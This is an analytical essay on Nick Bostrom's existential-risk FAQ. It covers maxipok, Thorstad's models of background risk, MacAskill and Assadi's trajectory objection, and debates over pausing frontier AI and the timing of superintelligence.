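Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, concluded that for standard utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", ahead of speeding up technology. He estimated that every second of delay in colonizing our local supercluster of galaxies means the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives, even if all of them are biological. That is a reason to develop technology faster, but nobody could realistically change the date of colonization by more than years or decades, while galaxies last for billions of years. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

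In the FAQ, Bostrom proposes a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it as an aid to setting priorities when people act out of concern for humankind as a whole. He says it is "not a principle of absolute validity", because there are clearly other moral ends, and in the paper he calls it "at best" a rule of thumb or prima facie suggestion.

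Maxipok differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. We can never rule out extinction, since a vacuum collapse that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago might reach us at any moment. The worst case for every action is therefore extinction. Under maximin, we would choose the action that is best if the end is near, which Bostrom says implies we should all start partying as if there were no tomorrow.

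### What the argument assumes

The calculation assumes that value adds up, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life is equally valuable whenever it occurs and whether or not the person would exist anyway. Bostrom says these assumptions could be relaxed. In *Astronomical Waste* he argues that it is enough for a significant part of what matters to add up in this way, and that the conclusion could still hold even with some discounting of the future.

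Leaving future people out of the calculation altogether makes a much bigger difference. With about eight billion people alive, reducing the risk of imminent extinction by $10^{-8}$ saves 80 lives in expectation, compared with a hundred million on Bostrom's most conservative estimate.

The calculation also takes tiny probabilities of vast benefits at face value. Bostrom acknowledges in a note that extremely small chances and infinite values raise important unresolved problems, which he leaves aside. MacAskill and Guive Assadi illustrate the difficulty in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) with a choice between a guaranteed future in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy and free lives, and a gamble with a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. Their intuition is that no future could be good enough to justify the gamble, but simply multiplying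 probabilities by values implies that some future would be.

In practice, nobody could tell whether an action lowers existential risk by $10^{-20}$ or raises it by the same amount. Bostrom says that the indirect effect of saving a billion lives on existential risk, "positive or negative", is almost certainly larger than the direct benefit. If that's right, the enormous numbers give little guidance about most actions, because we don't know whether those actions raise or lower the risk. The numbers are more useful when an action reduces risk by enough that someone can give a reason to expect the reduction.

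### Helping people who exist now

The FAQ's eighth question is whether we should help people who are alive and in need instead of reducing existential risk. Bostrom replies that the easy answer is to do both, and that this may be the correct answer. He says the question depends on deep problems in moral philosophy and population ethics, on which thoughtful people have reached no consensus, and that for now we are morally uncertain. But he says that under assumptions that are widely but not universally accepted, reducing existential risk is a dominant moral priority, provided we use "deontologically permissible" methods, meaning ones that don't violate anyone's rights or our duties to them.

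This answer is sensible and much more modest than the one before it, but it doesn't settle much for a donor. Although a society can do both, someone still has to decide how to spend the next pound.

Bostrom had already considered in 2003 how much extinction matters on a person-affecting view. If nobody now alive will live to enjoy the distant future, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them on average. He put that harm in the same broad range as poverty, hunger and disease, which makes preventing extinction very important but not completely dominant. Preventing it matters more if some living people might survive long enough to benefit from radical life extension and space colonization. But those people also have a reason to want technology sooner, before they die of old age. Bostrom returned to this trade-off in a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence.

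In the Global Priority paper, Bostrom also gives reasons that don't depend on utilitarianism. The philosopher Robert Adams thinks we owe some loyalty to the future of humanity as a vast shared project, which includes the search for knowledge and the hope for a more just society. We may have a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us. A catastrophe would frustrate many strong preferences people already have, and Bostrom thinks most of the world's population would probably favour preventing one if they thought about it carefully. A religious believer might think God would object to our destroying His masterpiece. And if a small genocide is wrong and a large one is no less wrong, killing everyone is presumably wrong too.

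These are good reasons to avoid a catastrophe, but they give us little idea how much else we should give up to avoid it. Bostrom accepts that the priority of reducing existential risk varies greatly between moral theories. He cites a dissenter, James Lenman, who argues that it largely doesn't matter when humanity goes extinct, as long as it isn't too soon. To show that reducing existential risk should take priority over everything else, Bostrom still needs something like the large numbers.

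### What if the risk never goes away?

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count and that value adds up. He argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that high existential risk nevertheless makes reducing it less valuable than people suppose. In his simplest model, every century humanity survives is worth the same amount *v*, every century carries the same risk *r*, and every existential catastrophe is an extinction. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is $(1-r)^i$, so the expected value of the future is

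$$V = v\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-r)^i = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth just 4*v*.

Now suppose we remove a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leave later centuries as dangerous as before. The chance of getting through this century rises by *fr*. Getting through is worth *v* for this century plus $v(1-r)/r$ for the later ones, which together make $v/r$. The gain is

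$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv$$

Suppose the risk is 20% in every century, and let *v* be the value of a century of human life. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, raises the expected value of the future from 4*v* to 4.1*v*. The gain is a tenth of *v* whatever the level of risk, because the risk cancels out. Even abolishing this century's risk would gain only *v*, which is a lot but not astronomical. In Bostrom's Earth-only scenario, a century contains about a billion lives. At 20% risk per century, cutting this century's risk by one millionth of a percentage point is therefore worth about 50 lives instead of a hundred million.

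The answers are so far apart because, as Thorstad (2023) explains in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Bostrom's sum makes sense only if the reduction applies to the total risk over the next billion years. To have even a $10^{-8}$ chance of lasting that long, humanity would need a constant risk of less than about two in a million per century. That is roughly 100,000 times lower than the 15–20% that many of the people making this argument believe we face now, so a seemingly tiny reduction in total risk requires a huge reduction in the risk per century.

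The assumed level of background risk can affect spending decisions. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated, on the most favourable of their three models, that a $250 billion biosecurity programme would cost between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life saved. When Thorstad adds a 20% risk per century from all causes, the cost rises to $50–200, compared with his benchmark of about $100 for the best global health charities.

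Assuming that the future improves over time strengthens the case for reducing existential risk less than one might expect. If the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries from now, removing a tenth of this century's risk gains 4.5*v* when the risk is 20% per century, but nearly 50,000*v* when it is 0.2%. On these assumptions, the argument that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly valuable is much stronger when the risk is low.

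In the Global Priority paper, Bostrom replies that the risk should fall sharply once humanity safely reaches technological maturity. There would then be many self-sustaining space colonies, so no disaster on a single planet could kill everyone. Fewer dangerous technologies would remain to be discovered. Civilization would be better at foreseeing danger because it would be superintelligent or have superintelligent advisers. It would also probably have solved its global coordination problems.

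Thorstad calls this pattern a "time of perils" and agrees that it could still make the argument work if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. The table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk if the risk is 20% per century until the dangerous period ends.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
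| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3.0*v* |

He doubts that both conditions hold. Space colonies would protect us well against asteroids, but an engineered pandemic or a hostile superintelligence that could take over Earth could probably reach Mars as well. Colonies light years apart would be safer, but are many millennia in the future. He also finds the hope that humanity will grow wiser too vague to justify expecting such a large drop in risk. But he explicitly sets aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the dangerous period. That possibility is close to one of Bostrom's main reasons, so he leaves this part of Bostrom's reply unanswered. This part is a conjecture about a civilization very unlike ours, and is hard to test.

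The argument may work even if the conjecture is unlikely. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* points out that Thorstad's conclusion requires near-certainty that risk will never fall almost to zero. Suppose there is a 99% chance that risk stays at 20% per century, and a 1% chance that it drops to one in ten million per century after this one. Surviving this century is then worth about 100,000*v* on average, and cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% gains about 2,000*v*. Almost all of this gain comes from the 1% scenario. That will bother anyone who distrusts arguments based on small probabilities, but 1% is not tiny, and it seems overconfident to give the scenario much less. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who similarly says it would be overconfident to assign either a very high or a very low probability to surviving for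 a billion years.

### Is avoiding catastrophe enough?

MacAskill and Assadi agree that the long-run future is enormously important, but they reject maxipok. Their objection is that an action can change the future in two ways. It can change the probability *P* that we avoid existential catastrophe, or it can change *K*, the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. Compare an action *x* with a baseline *b*, and count a catastrophe as worth zero. The gain from *x* is then

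$$(P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b)$$

They call the first term existential impact and the second trajectory impact. Maxipok ignores the second.

In the paper's main example, terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also permanently entrench authoritarian control and reduce moral and cultural diversity, lowering the value of civilization by 5% at all future times. If the future is worth 100 without the government, the existential impact is $0.01 \times 100 = 1$ and the trajectory impact is $1 \times (95 - 100) = -5$, for a net loss of 4. Following Maxipok would still mean choosing the world government. Forethought, the research group that published the paper, describes this in its summary, *Against Maxipok*, as "saving the world in a way that makes it worse".

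Maxipok would be safe if such cases never came up. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. It holds that nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and that nothing we do can move the future outside these two clusters. Bostrom made a similar point in a 2013 reply to Beckstead, writing that the concept of existential risk is more useful the more sharply the likely futures divide into very good and very bad ones. He also suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations "would over time asymptote to the optimal track".

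*Beyond Existential Risk* examines three reasons for believing this:

- Good societies might keep improving until they are close to ideal. But an immortal dictator might learn what is morally best and not care, or avoid hearing the arguments.
- There might be a limit to how good a future can be, and most surviving civilizations might get close to it. But there seems to be no similar limit to how bad a future can be, so bad futures could still differ greatly in value.
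- The best uses of resources might be thousands of times better than ordinary ones, so that any future without them is nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this.

Even if the best uses of resources are far better than the others, different groups might divide up space and use their shares very differently. The value of the future could then fall anywhere between the extremes, depending on how much each group controlled. This seems to be the strongest argument, since it assumes only that the groups would keep disagreeing.

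One could still defend maxipok by saying that everything short of catastrophe washes out over millions of years. MacAskill and Assadi reply that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and that settlers of distant star systems might be able to defend them against almost anyone. They think it at least as likely that values or institutions will become permanent this century as that humanity will go extinct. (If everything else did wash out, that would only support maximizing the chance that civilization survives, which is narrower than maxipok.)

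An online commenter on MacAskill and Assadi's work objected that maxipok is a heuristic, so it can't be true or false. The commenter thought it should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules people might follow, which a single counterexample doesn't settle. MacAskill and Assadi had turned it into a strict claim that in the highest-stakes decisions, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best at reducing existential risk. Bostrom may never have believed anything so strong. The commenter found Dichotomy more plausible in a weaker version, in which most permanent changes for the worse would destroy over 90% of the future's value and so count as existential catastrophes.

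This is a fair defence of the FAQ, where Bostrom calls maxipok a rule of thumb, but a weaker defence of his 2003 slogan about priorities one to four. How well the rule works depends on how much risk there is to remove. In the world government case, a permanent loss of 1% would cancel the benefit. But if an action raised our chance of avoiding catastrophe from 85% to 95%, it would have to make the surviving future more than 10% worse before it did net harm. Maxipok is therefore more reliable when large reductions in risk are available than when the remaining risk is small and the remedy is permanent.

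## What the FAQ recommends and how it has been used

If future technology carries most of the risk, the obvious remedy is to stop developing it. Bostrom rejects this, and on the Future of Humanity Institute's page he gives five reasons:

1. Some technologies reduce the risks that come from nature or from other technologies.
2. Never developing advanced technology would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity needs it to realize its full potential.
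3. We may sometimes have reasons to act other than minimizing existential risk.
4. Even a great effort to halt technology would probably fail, and the resulting disruption, conflict or one-sided restraint could easily increase the total risk.
5. There are more cost-effective ways to reduce the risk.

Bostrom allows exceptions, saying it makes good sense to try to stop or delay particular technologies such as biological weapons. He also says that working out the best technology policy overall is difficult.

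The second reason follows from his definition, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks a billion peaceful low-technology years would be a fine future. It also counts only against a permanent halt, because a temporary one destroys no potential. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. The third reason is moral.

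The other three are empirical. The first is clearly true of some technologies, but it is a reason to choose between technologies, and a selective halt would also do that. The fifth has little support, since Bostrom admits later in the FAQ that we know very little about which actions reduce risk most cheaply.

The fourth matters most today, because many people want to halt or slow the development of the most capable AI systems, known as frontier AI. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the companies that build these systems signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that society may need to buy time, but that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of development across the whole frontier. This supports Bostrom's view that a halt attempted now would probably fail. But the signatories also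 asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, so they evidently don't think a halt has to fail.

On 30 November Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that it was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei still considers a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes his remark that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One company can therefore slow down a little by itself, but not for long without losing its place. This tells us little about a halt that bound everyone.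 (Amodei and the signatories also have a financial interest in AI development continuing. Anthropic had joined the stock market eleven days earlier.)

Enforcing a pause could also be dangerous. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause at a panel that November, the entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a training ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". If Hodak is right, a halt would make permanent totalitarianism, one of the risks on Bostrom's list, more likely. How much surveillance a pause needs presumably depends on its length and scope. Checking that a few enormous data centres are idle for some months is much less intrusive than policing all computing forever.

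Bostrom's general "no" doesn't settle what to do about AI, which might be an exception, as biological weapons are. The FAQ gives no test for deciding which technologies are exceptions.

### The 2026 paper on timing

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers the AI case directly, but from a different moral starting point. He asks what would be best for people alive now, leaving out future generations. He argues that, by this standard, building superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for a fatal condition, because without it everyone now alive will die within decades.

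His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when

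$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40, \quad\text{so}\quad x < 1-\frac{40}{1400}\approx 97\%$$

This figure assumes that superintelligence would nearly abolish ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would give a ceiling of 33%.

A better question is how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let $p_0$ be the risk of launching today and $r$ the rate at which research shrinks it. Let $m_0 = 1/40$ and $m_1 = 1/1400$ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The wait that maximizes life expectancy is

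$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. These are the waits it produces for some sample values:

| Risk if launched today | Risk shrinks 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 0.6 years | 0.7 years |
| 20% | none | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
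| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. If progress is very slow, waiting adds too little safety to justify the deaths in the meantime, and if it is very fast, a long wait is unnecessary.

The model probably overstates the harm of short delays. A constant death rate of one in 40 would kill 2.5% of people every year, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, under 0.8% of the world's population. Most people with 40 years left are in little danger of dying next year. With a realistic death rate, the best wait for a 20% risk that shrinks by 10% a year would be roughly a decade rather than eight months.

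Bostrom adds that caring less about the distant future usually favours waiting to launch superintelligence. So does risk aversion, since few people would bet their lives on a coin flip to double their remaining years. If life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, that favours an earlier launch. Giving extra weight to the worst off does too, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait.

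The most useful refinement separates the time needed to build a system from any pause before deploying it. Researchers can learn far more about safety once they have the system to study, so time is most valuable just after the system is built. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In a further model that includes safety tests, the best plan is a rule for responding to the results instead of a fixed date.

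He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong, expanding on the fourth reason in the FAQ. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones, push the work towards less scrupulous developers or the military, or become a permanent ban. Improvements in chips and algorithms might accumulate in the meantime and cause a more explosive advance when the pause ended. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading company to use some of its lead for extra precautions, because this needs no enforcement and ends when a rival catches up. Anthropic's delay is similar, although it came before training, when extra time is less useful by Bostrom's reasoning.

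The change of standpoint from the FAQ greatly affects how long a delay is justified. In the 2026 model, with the risk at 20%, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by about two percentage points, whereas in the FAQ's moral framework a cut of one percentage point would justify waiting for millions of years. Bostrom hasn't necessarily changed his mind, since according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his 2014 book, he had already written there that the person-affecting perspective favours speed. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to analyse timing from the impersonal perspective as well, but put it off and might never do it.

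Critics object that the starting point is too weak to support practical conclusions. In the LessWrong discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one commenter said the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and predicted that people would quote it loosely to support acceleration. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but that it may be one component of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

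The objection is strong against anyone who treats the results as policy. On a strict person-affecting view, it would be no loss if everyone now alive lived happily and no children were ever born again, and very few people believe that. Bostrom says his analysis implies no particular policy, but a memorable slogan about moving swiftly is likely to reach more people than that disclaimer.

### What Bostrom advises

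The FAQ's practical advice is tentative. Bostrom's first example is paying for more mapping of large asteroids, so that people could try to deflect any on a collision course. This would remove a modest fraction of a small risk, so it is unlikely to be the best option. He thinks it might still do more expected good than conventional philanthropy, but this isn't obvious, because conventional philanthropy may also affect existential risk by changing the chances of war or the speed of technological progress.

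His second example is a refuge, which he considers somewhat more cost-effective. It might be deep underground, easy to defend, and stocked with supplies for a decade or more and tools for subsistence farming afterwards. Ideally a quarantined population would live there all the time, presumably because a plague could spread widely before anyone knew to take shelter. A refuge would help against many disasters, including some that nobody has thought of, but it would do little against a permanent dictatorship or a hostile superintelligence that could dig its way in.

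Bostrom offers both only as illustrations. He says more targeted ideas would probably be much more cost-effective, but doesn't name any. He prefers research into the risks and possible countermeasures, because when people know so little about which actions work, finding out may be worth more than acting on a guess. For the same reason, he recommends building fundraising networks and raising awareness of the subject, so that people are better able to act on the findings later.

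This was a good argument when hardly anyone worked on the subject, but it has limits. Spreading true information can cause harm, as Bostrom himself argued in a 2011 paper on "information hazards", but the FAQ contains no warning about this. It can also be hard to tell, even afterwards, whether research helped. Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, notes that Jan Leike and Paul Christiano spent time at Bostrom's institute before helping to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training AI on people's judgments of its answers. The method made models better at following instructions, but it also made them more useful, which probably sped up the race to build them.

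Bostrom says everyone can help by linking to the site, translating papers or covering the topic sensibly. He thinks the best contribution for most people is probably money, because a donor can keep the job they are good at and pay a specialist to do the research. This advice is reasonable, although Bostrom stood to benefit from it, since the first organization he suggests was his own.

Bostrom suggests that so few people worked on existential risk because the subject can seem silly and impersonal. It can seem silly because no existential catastrophe has ever happened, the biggest risks sound futuristic, and the topic had been taken up by cranks but by few prestigious institutions. It can seem impersonal because there are no identifiable victims and nobody in particular responsible. He doubts that gloominess is the explanation, since war, famine and disease are gloomy too, and plenty of researchers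 and philanthropists work on them, partly because progress brings such great gains.

Bostrom cites no evidence for this explanation, but it is plausible, and part of it has since become less true. Although the victims are still hypothetical, the subject looks less eccentric now that company chiefs write essays about it and more than a thousand AI company employees have signed a public statement on it.

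### The organizations he named

The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. It began in 2005 with a small part of the IT entrepreneur James Martin's donation of more than £70 million to Oxford. By Ough's account, its share was enough to employ a few people for three years. The institute's closing statement describes growing "administrative headwinds" within the Faculty of Philosophy, which froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Oxford called the decision difficult and acknowledged the institute's important contribution in a statement quoted in the LessWrong thread *FHI Future of Humanity Institute has shut down*. Bostrom now runs a nonprofit called the Macrostrategy Research Initiative.

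The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has moved towards supporting the kind of halt Bostrom argued against. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, call for a global ban on advanced AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom opens his timing paper by disagreeing with them, but notes that they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Their ban would therefore not be the permanent failure that the FAQ counts as a catastrophe.

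Two organizations in the FAQ, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, were still being set up when it was written. Both now exist, and the Future of Life Institute became widely known in 2023 for an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months. Bostrom also mentions an Existential Risk Reduction Career Network.

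### The FAQ as an introduction

The first readers to discuss the FAQ in public were mostly worried about how it looked. In the 2011 LessWrong thread *existential-risk.org by Nick Bostrom*, one commenter found a "disturbing number of typos" and thought the design dated. The commenter also wondered who the site was for, since its page on the concept of existential risk mentioned "singletons" and "simulators" without explaining them. Others replied that such ideas already strike people as weird, so every small sign of crankiness does extra damage. Bostrom also thinks the subject suffers from seeming silly.

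Another reader called the FAQ well written and the site a good resource to point people to, and hoped nitpicking wouldn't dominate the response. Bostrom joined the discussion, welcomed even nitpicky comments, and said he wasn't a web designer and would gratefully accept a better design. He changed the site's address and appearance and made other improvements. The surviving text no longer contains the typos readers quoted.

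The complaint about unexplained terms also applies to the FAQ, which mentions simulation shutdown, observation selection theory and "deontologically permissible methods" without defining them. Otherwise it is a good short introduction. Bostrom raises the objections a sceptical reader is likely to have and is open about how uncertain many of his answers are. The FAQ's main weakness for a beginner is the lack of examples of how a catastrophe might unfold, which makes the risks harder to take seriously.

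The clearest later use of the FAQ is in the existential risk entry of the wiki for LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a related site for AI safety research. Ruben Bloom, Ben Pace and other contributors quote the Future of Humanity Institute's FAQ to explain that "humanity" doesn't mean the biological species. They don't take their figures from it, and they give $10^{54}$ as a number of future lives, while Bostrom gives it as a number of years of life. Since LessWrong readers had been discussing existential risk for years, the quotation is poor evidence that the FAQ reached the newcomers it was written for.

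The Global Priority paper has been more visible than the FAQ. The institute's closing page lists it among the key papers, Bostrom features it on his home page, and *Nick Bostrom an introduction*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, has a section on it. Since the paper and the FAQ share whole passages, many people have probably encountered the FAQ's arguments without reading the FAQ.
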